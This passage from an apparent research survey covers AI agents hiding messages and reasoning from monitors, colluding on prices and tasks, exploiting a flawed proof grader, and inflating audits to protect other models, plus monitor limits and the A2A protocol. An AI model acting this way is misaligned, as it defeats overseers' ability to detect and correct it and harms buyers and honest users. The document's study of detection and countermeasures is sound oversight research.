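Most later tests give the models a scheme for hiding messages instead of requiring them to agree on one. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues found in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* that leading models could hide a short message in other text. They had much weaker evidence that models could also reason in hidden form, and a later replication attempt suggests that the small benefit they measured came from something other than hidden reasoning.

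That attempt is part of the most careful comparison so far, *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026). The paper separates two skills that people often treat as one. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has. In steganographic reasoning, it works through a problem inside text that appears to be about something else, and uses the hidden steps to reach the answer.

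Researchers trained the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for accurate hiding and reducing the reward when a monitor found the text suspicious. It learned messaging almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps. Its hidden reasoning was stuck at 69% accuracy after 760 steps, on a task where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then trained six models directly on correct examples. The models that learned hidden reasoning needed 2.4 to 20 times as much training for it as for messaging, and several models did not learn it within the training budget.

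The exception was a packing puzzle whose solution involves many arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5, with no special training, reasoned in hidden form on this puzzle and got 92% of the answers right, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything first. The other eight models in that test failed. A much larger Qwen model also learned to reason in hidden form when the researchers rewarded only the final answer.

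The results are reassuring for people who monitor chains of thought, as Schulz and colleagues say, but less so for people who monitor messages between agents. An agent that wants to pass on a password or a signal to start needs only to send a hidden message, which the models learned to do easily. It can plan in its own reasoning, which an overseer who reads only the messages never sees. The researchers also applied their strongest training methods to models below the frontier, and in each setting the more capable model was the one that succeeded.

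The common test for hidden messages asks one model to hide a message and another to recover it, then counts the successes. For *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,200 responses from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and used a fixed program to check what each text contained. In 168 cases, the program could reconstruct a message that the receiving model had missed. A count of successes would have recorded these cases as failures without showing which model had failed.

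In 706 responses, the program found the message in a pattern that the instructions had not specified. Gemini wrote 675 of these, or 28% of its texts. The researchers gave all three models the original instructions and 158 texts that used one such pattern, nearly all of them by Gemini. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku one. A monitor built on one company's model could therefore miss messages that another company's model reads easily. Part of the gap comes from not knowing how to extract the symbols. When the researchers explained this, Claude Haiku's score on a mixed sample of 72 texts rose from 5 to 57.

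A test can also mislead when the model recovers the message. Tailor and colleagues changed a single letter of the hidden message in 58 texts that Gemini had read correctly. Gemini returned the old message 44 times and the new one four times. It may have been guessing the most likely word from part of the evidence, as a person reads past a misprint. A model that guesses this way would do well with common words but badly with a random password.

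### Whether deployed agents do this

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of deployed agents hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

OpenAI's agents had reason to hide their plans, because they were aiming to fool a scorer they imagined. Yet they wrote to one another in readable English on an unwatched message board, which was much easier than disguising the text.

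The absence of known cases is weak evidence that models don't send hidden messages, because good steganography looks like ordinary text and few developers have published tests for it. Odd text is also inconclusive. OpenAI's o3 used strange word choices in its reasoning, and Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) say in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that it is unclear whether these were harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

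### Who benefits from the message

Cachin's measure requires a warden who knows what ordinary letters look like. Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody knows this for text written by language models. Collecting a sample of innocent text would require already knowing which texts hide nothing, and normal writing differs a lot between models.

Their alternative ignores the look of a message and measures its usefulness. An auditor gives the same message to the receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that lacks the key. For each of them the auditor compares scores on some task with and without the message, as in the test of whether readers understand Emergence's agents, and calls the improvement $I$. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's. Dividing it by the receiver's improvement gives the share of the message's usefulness that the sentinel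 cannot get at:

$\Delta = 1 - \frac{I_{sentinel}}{I_{receiver}}$

If a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the improvements are 40 and 10 points, and $\Delta$ is 0.75.

The researchers tested the measure on models they had trained to track coin flips while reasoning in a private vocabulary. The gap was close to zero when the sentinel shared the whole vocabulary, 0.29 when it shared half, and 0.92 when it shared none.

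The result depends on which question and sentinel the auditor chooses. In another experiment, the same disguised text produced almost no gap for one question and a large gap for another, so an auditor who asks the wrong question will find nothing. The sentinel must also be well matched to the receiver. A weak sentinel gained more from plain, readable reasoning than the receiver did because it had more to learn, which made the gap negative.

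Jargon that the agents developed by accident would also produce a gap if the sentinel had not read their earlier conversations. The measure shows that one reader has an advantage over another, but not whether anyone meant to create it. This is a weakness for someone who wants to prove deception, but it may not matter to an overseer who only wants to know whether the monitor is missing something.

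### Reading the models' internal activity

Probes, which OpenAI's monitors use to check activations, can also help detect collusion. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) attached a probe to each agent in a group and combined the scores. They trained the probes on committee debates in which some members secretly pushed for a particular vote, then tested them on blackjack games. In half of the 40 games, one player counted cards and passed the count to a partner through innocent-sounding table talk, using signals the two had agreed on in a private channel.

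The standard score for such a detector, AUROC, is the chance that it rates a random case with hidden signals above a random case without them, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on each of four open-weight models. Claude Sonnet read the transcripts and caught only 11 of the 20 games with hidden signals, even after seeing examples from the training debates.

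With only 20 innocent games, a detector that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%. For other kinds of collusion, such as sabotaged code reviews, Rose and colleagues report results at a 1% false-alarm rate for only one model, and the best method caught 38% of cases. It also did much worse on collusion that nobody had instructed, with a best score of 0.73.

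*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) raises a more basic objection. In the original training debates, every guilty agent had been instructed to collude and no innocent agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman ran 2,500 committee discussions with Qwen3-14B and included agents that received the instruction but refused. A probe built using Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish these agents from the real colluders, scoring 0.46. A better probe scored a perfect 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when the instruction and the private messages were removed from the text the model was processing.

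Mohsin and Rahman did not repeat the blackjack test, but the card counters had also been told to collude, so the near-perfect scores may partly reflect those instructions. They then trained a probe on agents that had all read the same prompt and chosen freely whether to join in, so the probe could not rely on the instruction. It still partly detected the decision, scoring 0.73 after the same removal. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its best version caught 45% of attempts.

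A probe that recognises instructions is still useful when an outsider has slipped an instruction into an agent's input without the operator's knowledge. But all these methods need access to the internal activity of every agent in the group. An operator who rents a closed model lacks this access, and no organisation can look inside the models that another one runs, as *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) points out. Probes therefore suit a developer that watches its own agents much better than they suit a platform like Moltbook.

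### Finding 100 conversations in a million

Suppose that 100 conversations out of a million contain a hidden message, and that a monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 95 conversations and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than 1% of its 10,094 flags would be correct. At ten minutes per flag, reviewers would need nearly 1,700 hours, and the text would often look harmless to them even when the flag was correct.

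For half of the flags to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in 10,500. No detector described here comes close to that rate. When Mohsin and Rahman set their decision probe to allow one false alarm per thousand innocent discussions, it caught 24% of attempts. In the example, it would catch 24 of the 100 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman tested it on 3,894 innocent discussions, far more than the 20 blackjack games but still too few to measure a rate of one in 10,500.

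A second check on the flagged conversations would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to the first check's. A second test of the same quality would then leave about 90 real flags and 100 false ones. Two monitors that read the same text are likely to share some mistakes, so the second check should look at something else, such as what the receiving model did next.

### Countermeasures and their costs

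An operator can also try to destroy hidden content without finding it first, by having another model paraphrase each message before delivery. Paraphrasing removes anything that depends on the exact wording, but not what depends on the meaning. If a sender could truthfully report any of eight equally suitable facts, its choice can carry three bits ($\log_2 8$) of hidden information, and a faithful paraphrase preserves that choice. Motwani and colleagues proved a general version of this limit.

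Rewriting messages takes time and computing power, and it can damage honest work. A coding agent may need an exact file name or error message, and if a message is changed in transit, the sender and receiver will have different records of the conversation. Anwar and colleagues reduced the damage by training a paraphraser to make messages more useful to the sentinel while leaving the receiver's answers unchanged. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap in their coin-flip task, but they trained it against a private vocabulary that they had created themselves.

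Paraphrasing can also serve as a test. Anthropic has trained one copy of a model on another model's original reasoning and a second copy on a paraphrase, to see whether the first learns more. A difference could mean that the original hid something or that the paraphraser dropped a legitimate step. Finding no difference would not rule out a hidden message, because some hidden content survives paraphrasing.

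Narrowing the format leaves the sender with fewer choices. A form with ten possible tasks and three possible statuses allows 30 different messages, or just under five bits, whereas a few sentences of free text allow vastly more. The packing puzzle shows that a rigid, repetitive format isn't enough by itself, since hidden reasoning worked in just such a format. The form has to remove arbitrary choices, for example by having software set the order of entries. The drawback is that agents can report only what the form's designer anticipated, which may leave them unable to report an unexpected danger.

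The third approach leaves messages unchanged and compares the receiver's behaviour with what the visible text justifies. In the blackjack games, the researchers could measure the collusion without understanding the signals, by checking whether the partner's bets followed a card count that it could not have learned openly. An operator can do something similar by giving the visible message to a trusted model and asking whether it would have acted as the receiver did.

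This is probably the most promising of the three for agents that one operator runs, because it works even against hidden content that no test of the text could detect. However, it takes a lot of extra computation, because the operator has to run a second model on each message it checks, in a sandbox where the resulting actions do no harm. The receiver may also have good reasons for its action that appear nowhere in the message, which can cause false alarms. The comparison covers only a limited period, so an agent that receives a hidden instruction today and acts on it next week would pass.

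## Experiments on collusion between agents

Agents can also collude without sending each other any messages, as the pricing programs at German petrol stations seem to have done. Experiments on collusion therefore have to measure what agents do as well as what they write.

### Agreement, restraint and talk

Agents collude explicitly when they communicate a plan and then carry it out, and tacitly when each learns to hold back because the others do. Some agents collude only in talk, making a plan together and then acting much as they would have without it.

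| Kind | Is there a plan in the messages? | Do the actions cause harm? | What a monitor of messages finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Yes | Yes | The plan, unless the agents hide it |
| Tacit collusion | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Collusion in talk | Yes | No | A plan that had little effect |

Tacit collusion works because rivals can see each other's prices. A seller that raises its price and waits is in effect offering to collude, and a rival accepts by raising its own price. This exchange would be visible only in a list of prices.

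### A market with two sellers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If each seller makes 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns a profit of 30 × 30 = 900. Neither could earn more by changing only its own output, so economists treat this as the competitive outcome (a Nash equilibrium). If the two acted as a single monopolist, each would make 22.5 units, the price would be 55, and each would earn 22.5 × 45 = 1,012.5.

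The collusion index measures how far the sellers have moved from the first outcome towards the second:

$K = \frac{\pi_{observed} - \pi_{competition}}{\pi_{collusion} - \pi_{competition}}$

where $\pi$ is the profit per seller. An observed profit of 970 gives

$K = \frac{970 - 900}{1012.5 - 900} = \frac{70}{112.5} \approx 0.62$

so the sellers have captured 62% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring. An index of 0 means ordinary competition, and a negative one means that they compete even harder than that.

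Some researchers calculate the index from prices instead, which can give a very different result. If both sellers produce the same amount, they each earn 970 at a price of about 45.8, which gives an index of (45.8 − 40) / (55 − 40), or 0.39. They would also each earn 970 if they cut output too far and the price rose to about 64. The profit index would still be 0.62, although buyers would be much worse off.

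Under full collusion, each seller is tempted to produce more. If one keeps to 22.5 units, the other can make 33.75 and earn about 1,139 in that round. But if the first seller responds by competing from then on, the other gains 127 once and loses 112.5 in every later round. Holding back is therefore more profitable if a seller values next round's profit at more than about 53% of the same profit now. The sellers don't need an agreement to do this, only an expectation that the other will respond.

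### Language models that set prices

The experiments with language models began with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two agents running GPT-4 each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. The products were similar but not identical, so the firm charging more kept some of its customers. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them how demand worked or that the rival was a program.

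The researchers compared two sets of instructions that both made long-run profit the top priority. The first also told the agent not to do anything that undermined profitability, while the second reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each set, prices ended above the competitive level. With the first set, profits came close to what a monopolist would earn, and some prices exceeded a monopolist's. Neither set mentioned collusion, so someone checking the instructions for forbidden content would have passed both. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

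The agents' notes suggest that they priced as they did partly to avoid a price war. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. When the agent chose again, it set substantially higher prices. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't fully explain the increase, because replacing the notes with sentences about undercutting led to lower prices.

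A monitor reading these notes would have found little evidence of collusion. Only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war, and any shop manager might write about wanting to avoid one.

The strength of the effect depends on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first set of instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second set, the average price was below the competitive level.

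Whether agents collude also depends on how a company connects the model to its market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs end up pricing near cost there. Language model agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set one price per round kept prices high. Other agents saw a summary of their own past profits and, once every 25 rounds, chose a range of prices with a probability for each. When two of these agents competed, their prices fell towards the competitive level. The set-ups differed in several ways at once, so the experiment does not identify a single cause, but Bichler and colleagues sensibly conclude that auditors need to check more than the model and its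 prompt.

They also avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific legal meaning. One of their results supports this caution. A simple learning program that tracked only its own profits, and had no information that a rival existed, played against a copy of itself and ended 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. A high index therefore shows that buyers are paying too much, but not that the sellers have reached any understanding.

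### Plans that agents do not carry out

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that are supposed to work as a team, unlike pricing agents, which are rivals. In one task, the agents divide up software jobs. Each agent knows its own skills and free hours. They discuss the jobs on a shared channel, and then each claims one. The team does well if it completes important jobs at low cost and no two agents claim the same job.

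The researchers gave two randomly chosen members of the team a private channel and left everyone's instructions unchanged. They measured the agents' messages and actions separately. Another model rated the messages from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 5. To assess actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have scored by choosing differently while the other agents' choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's.

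Across 19 models, the private channel raised the talk rating by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on what the agents did. The pair gained some advantage in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance alone would produce.

The agents' messages were often mild. Nakamura and colleagues present one message as unprompted collusion, but it suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work, as a good teammate might. The private channel also gave the agents more opportunity to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy.

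When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint score, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. But agents sometimes failed to carry out their plans, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". A pair running Kimi K2 gained little from colluding even when it chose first, because the agents did not take the better jobs available. In a simulated hospital, colluding groups achieved their aims more reliably if they included the agent that distributed supplies, so an operator with limited time should first watch the agents that control shared resources.

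Models may readily accept an unfair advantage. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents secret tools for colluding in two games. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, even when the offer described the tools as unfair. One of the games is about bluffing, so an agent could reasonably see a secret tool as part of the play. Accepting a tool is also different from using it, and the study measures the two separately.

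### A hundred mathematics agents

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which cheating spread through a group of agents while other members tried to stop it. Clark gives a detailed account in *Import AI 472*. DeepMind gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and told them that it would reject any proof that bypassed the checks. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a library that published every proof the automatic grader accepted.

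After 57 minutes the agents had solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw that made the grader accept false proofs. The library published the proofs because the grader had accepted them, so other agents could copy the trick. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
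| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Never learned of the flaw in time |

Nearly two thirds of the agents that knew about the flaw objected. One filed bug reports and stopped work until the organisers restored integrity. Another announced on the public board that all the solutions were fake, and several proposed repairs to the grader. Some of the agents that cheated also proposed repairs.

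The objections changed nothing, because nobody was reading the reports as they came in and the agents had no way to dispute or remove a false proof. Solved problems also disappeared from the list, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a real proof and lose the problem when another agent submitted a false one first. Some of the agents that were won over gave this as a reason for joining in. Others saw the grader accept false proofs and concluded that the threat of rejection was a bluff.

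The cheating was only partly collusion. The agents who cheated were competing for credit, and the trick spread at first because the library displayed it, though agents later passed it on in private messages. An operator who read only those messages would have noticed late, but a check on the library could have caught the first false proof. The sudden jump in the number of solved problems was also a warning.

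On OpenAI's package server, by contrast, METR found no agent that tried to tell a human. DeepMind's agents had an explicit ban on cheating and a tool for reporting problems, which may have helped. The models also differed, and at least one of the DeepMind agents that objected suspected that its alignment was being tested. A single run can't show which of these differences mattered most, but a reporting tool is easy enough to provide that operators should probably include one anyway and have someone read the reports.

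### Testing remedies

A regulator, or a company that runs a group of agents, could forbid collusion or make it unprofitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a market taken from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). Agents in that market decide how much of each product to make, and they tend to divide the products among themselves so that each agent faces less competition. In one condition, the researchers added a written ban on collusion to the agents' instructions. In another, they published rules with penalties and ways for an agent to return to good standing. One program checked the public market results for violations, and a second applied the penalties and recorded them in a log that it could add to but not change.

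Garra tested a warning that the market was monitored and, separately, a hidden penalty. The penalty reduced an agent's profit when prices stayed above the competitive level, and the agent saw only the lower profit. Nakamura and colleagues tried an auditor, a model that read the private channel and reported any coalition on the public one. They also gave agents a reliable record they could use to check what others told them.

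| Remedy | Study | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the instructions | Garra | Collusion index (prices) | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Hidden penalty | Garra | Collusion index (prices) | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Written ban | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Runs with severe collusion | 50% | No reliable improvement |
| Published rules with penalties | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 5.6% |
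| Auditor on the private channel | Nakamura and colleagues | Advantage of the colluding pair | 3.80 | 0.42 |
| Reliable shared record | Nakamura and colleagues | False claims believed | 20% | 0% |

Penalties worked better than instructions in both market studies. The evidence for published rules is stronger because that study had 90 runs per condition, compared with seven in Garra's experiment. Instructions can still have an effect, though. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that GPT-5-mini responded when they told it to avoid collusion.

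The hidden penalty would be hard to copy in a real market. Garra could calculate it from the exact competitive and monopoly prices because the simulation supplied the costs and the demand formula. A regulator would have to estimate both, and if it estimated them poorly, it would punish honest sellers for having high costs. Public market results are easier to observe, but if penalties were based on them, agents might learn to avoid the patterns that trigger a penalty while still keeping output low. The main measures in *Institutional AI* concern how agents divide the market, so they could miss some of this behavior.

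Garra also added a third seller that chose random prices around the old competitive level. This had the largest effect and pushed the average price below the new competitive level in every run. It is also the least surprising result, since more sellers usually means lower prices. A regulator also can't easily create a new company.

The auditor's result comes from 40 pairs of runs, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.1 points. The colluding agents had instructions to collude, which probably made their plans easy to recognise. The auditor was told to count any private agreement about who does which job as collusion, so it would also have flagged useful teamwork. It could do nothing about agents that collude without talking.

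An AI agent that audits another may inflate its review if a poor one could get the other agent shut down. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven models by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. An operator can reduce the risk of inflated reviews by not telling the auditor what will happen to the agents it reviews, and can test the auditor with planted errors, as with human reviewers.

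Reporting by fellow agents has a similar weakness. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* staged misconduct for agents to discover and found that how often they reported it varied widely between model families. DeepMind's 24% is therefore a poor guide to what a group running another model would do. An absence of reports may mean that nothing is wrong, or that the agents rarely report anything.

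### From short games to deployed systems

Companies have started using language models to help set prices. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. These systems are too new to have produced much public data, so Keppo and colleagues tried to make the experiments more like real markets, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
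|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and an older type of learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

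Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion. An impatient agent gives less weight to future losses from a price war, and an agent that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot tell when to retaliate. A difference in model size didn't help buyers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The figure for three sellers looks odd because competition normally pushes prices lower with three sellers than with two, which leaves more room above the competitive level. With five sellers, lasting collusion did not develop during the experiment.

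These results give less reason to expect collusion in a market with many different sellers. They are less reassuring about a market where two or three large sellers rent the same model, buy the same data and connect the model to the data in the same way. Field evidence on older pricing programs is consistent with this, since margins at German petrol stations rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the programs.

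The team experiments are further from real deployments. In *Colosseum*, each agent chooses after a short discussion, without a long history in which to build trust or punish a partner that breaks a promise. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reports that agents can work well when they treat one another as tools, but still have trouble dealing with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. If agents get better at this, plans that now fail may succeed. Outside the laboratory, hundreds of OpenAI's agents have already carried out a shared plan over several days.

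An operator can test its own pricing agent without waiting for field data by restarting it from a saved point and showing it a history in which the rival has just cut its price. The operator can then see whether the agent competes for customers or retaliates for several rounds and then returns to the old price. A regulator could ask for the same test. The test would have to run the agent exactly as the company does, with the same market data and the same frequency of price setting, because the same model may compete in one set-up and keep prices high in another.

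## Agent2Agent and other proposals for identifying agents and recording their messages

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open standard for messages between AI agents that different companies run. Google launched it in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. In August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. The current version, 1.0, dates from March 2026. More than 150 organisations back the standard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), and Huawei uses it for messages between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps.

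Far fewer companies seem to use A2A than back it. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counted 5 users among 22 AI firms in November. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, likes the protocol but complains that the most advanced multi-agent work still happens on a single machine. A2A logs would therefore cover only a small share of the messages agents send one another today. The protocol is still worth studying in detail because it shows how much competing companies were willing to agree on.

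### A purchase, step by step

Suppose a restaurant's agent wants to buy 200 plates from a wholesaler's agent. In A2A's terms, the buyer's agent is the client and the seller's agent is the server.

The buyer's agent first has to find the seller's agent. Every A2A server must publish an Agent Card, a file that gives the agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. The buyer's agent can fetch the card from a standard location on the seller's website, look it up in a catalogue, or use an address its operator has entered.

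Next the restaurant's agent needs credentials, which the protocol leaves the two companies to arrange. The restaurant might open a trade account and receive a secret key. Its agent sends the key with every request, and the seller's side must check it each time.

The buyer's agent then asks the price of 200 plates delivered by Friday. The seller's agent could reply with a single message, but an order takes longer, so it opens a task. It gives the task a unique ID and normally adds a context ID, which groups everything in the same conversation. The buyer's agent can check the task's state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or have the seller's agent notify it of changes.

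If the seller's agent needs the delivery address, it changes the task's state to "input required" and asks for it. The buyer's agent replies under the same task ID. If the order later needs a person's approval, the seller's agent changes the state to "authorisation required", and the buyer's agent can pass the request to the restaurant's owner. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) stresses that this state does not itself authorise anything, and that one approval does not cover later requests. Payment goes through a separate protocol.

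When the order is ready, the seller's agent attaches the confirmation to the task and marks it completed. A completed task accepts no more messages, so a complaint about broken plates needs a new task, which can refer to the old one.

### What the protocol requires and what it hides

Each operator can log every message its agent sends or receives, with the time, IDs and any change in the task's state. The restaurant's operator may also have its agent's transcript, which would show the owner's instructions and the other quotes the agent looked at. The wholesaler may have a transcript of its agent checking stock and setting the price. Neither side receives the other's transcript.

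The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a principle called "opaque execution", which means that agents work together without revealing their reasoning, memory or tools. This is sensible in a purchase. If a buying agent's owner is willing to pay up to £9 a plate, the agent's reasoning probably contains that figure, and a seller who could read it would charge £9. But opaque execution also means an A2A log can't show why an agent sent a message.

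| Matter | Status in A2A |
|---|---|
| Publishing a card for the server | Required |
| Encrypting messages in transit, outside of testing | Required |
| A unique ID for every task | Required |
| Logging security events, audit trails for sensitive operations | Recommended |
| Passing on a shared trace number | Recommended in the project's guidance for companies |
| Naming the organisation behind the agent | Optional |
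| Signing the card | Optional |
| Keeping every message in the task's history | Up to the server |
| Reasoning, memory and tools | Not shared |

An operator with a good reason may skip anything that is only "recommended", so two companies can follow the protocol and still have very little to show an investigator. The history is an especially weak record because the seller's agent decides which messages to keep in it, and messages from before the task began may be missing. A buyer that expects a dispute should keep its own copy of the messages.

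The seller also learns less about the buyer through the protocol than the buyer learns about the seller, because only servers need a card. A client needs valid credentials, and its messages carry the label "user" whether they come from an agent, a script or a person. Dougherty recommends A2A as a way for people to talk to agents. As on Moltbook, the messages alone do not prove that an AI wrote them.

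### Who is behind an agent

The idea of giving agents identifiers is older than A2A. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed identifiers that indicate whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. Unlike a watermark, which marks only text, images or sound, an identifier would also cover an agent's use of tools and websites. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) called for identifiers that show which developer is accountable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) extended the idea by proposing shared systems for tying an agent to a person or company, certifying its properties and undoing its mistakes.

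A2A's nearest equivalent is a signed card that names the agent's provider. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", but, as Ghumare points out, a signature protects the card against changes without proving who is behind it. A fraudster can write a card in a well-known wholesaler's name and sign it with their own key. A buyer needs a trusted source that links the key to the real company, and A2A has no standard registry that does this. OpenAI's agents had the same problem when they began signing messages on the package server, because nobody had vouched for their keys.

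*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an online index, lists 421 providers that publish a card and grades 258 of the cards, or 61%, as conforming to version 1.0. Its own description, that most published cards are "not actually A2A", does not fit this count. A card can conform without a signature or the name of an organisation, so a buyer cannot rely on conformance to learn whom to hold responsible.

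Identity is harder to track when an agent acts for a person inside a company. The data company Eon ran into this problem when it moved some of its assistant's specialist agents behind A2A, as it describes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. The right answer to a question about "active customers" can depend on the team and region of the person asking. Eon found no proper place in the protocol for the user's identity, so it put it in the context ID. This works because Eon runs both the client and the server. Version 1.0 of the protocol advises clients not to supply their own context IDs unless they know how the server will handle them. Under A2A's own guidance, *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, identity belongs in the credentials sent alongside messages rather than in the messages themselves.

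With three parties, the credentials may no longer be enough. If the wholesaler's agent hires a courier's agent, the courier sees the wholesaler's credentials and may learn nothing about the restaurant owner who made the original request. Trent (2026) argues in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* that the user's identity is lost at two hops.

One proposal on A2A's code repository, the "Agent Passport System", would give each agent its own key and let it pass on limited permissions. Cancelling a permission would also cancel every permission derived from it. A2A had not adopted the proposal by mid-2026, according to *A2A Protocol*, an anonymous reference site. NIST, the US standards agency, asked in February 2026 how companies could identify agents, keep tamper-proof records of their actions and tie those actions to a person's authorisation. The Scaling Trust programme at ARIA, a British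 government research agency, funds research on how agents can negotiate and check one another's claims.

There may soon be too many competing schemes for identifying agents. Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, calls the competition between protocols for communication, payments and identity a "land grab". Edwards runs companies that sell identity technology, so he has a stake in the outcome, but the risk is real because an identifier from one scheme is of little use to a company that recognises only another.

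### Joining two operators' logs

The restaurant and the wholesaler can match their logs by task ID, which both have. The courier can't match its logs to the restaurant's this way, because its agent creates a new task with a new ID, and only the wholesaler knows that the two tasks belong together. This is the broken attribution chain that Reid and colleagues describe.

A shared trace number makes it possible to link logs kept by different companies. Suppose a restaurant owner's software places an order with a wholesaler, whose software then books a courier. The restaurant's software sends a random number with its first request. The wholesaler's software records its own steps under that number and passes it to the courier's software, which also records its steps under it. Each step also gets its own number and is logged with the number of the step that caused it. Someone who collects all three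 logs can then rebuild the order of events from the owner's instruction to the delivery. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* recommends this kind of tracing and advises both client and server to keep detailed logs.

If one company in the middle drops the trace number, the records before and after that point can no longer be linked by it. Somebody also still has to bring the logs together. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, documents how to show two A2A agents in a single trace, but in its example both agents run in one script. Two competitors would have to send their records to the same service or agree to exchange them after an incident. Hugging Face and OpenAI did eventually combine what they knew. A trace number would have shortened that work, but the attacking agents had no reason to send one.

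### Records that nobody can change unnoticed

Encryption protects a message in transit, but each operator can alter its own copy afterward. If the restaurant's log shows an order for 200 plates and the wholesaler's shows 2,000, A2A gives a judge no way to tell which is genuine.

A digital signature on each message would settle this, because the wholesaler could not sign an order for 2,000 plates without the restaurant's secret key. The signature should also cover the task ID and the time, or the wholesaler could present an old order as a new one. A2A defines signatures only for cards, but two companies could add message signatures as an extension.

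Signatures do not reveal that a message is missing. For this an operator can chain its log entries together. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if one character of the text changes. Each entry $m_n$ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

$h_n = H(m_n, h_{n-1})$

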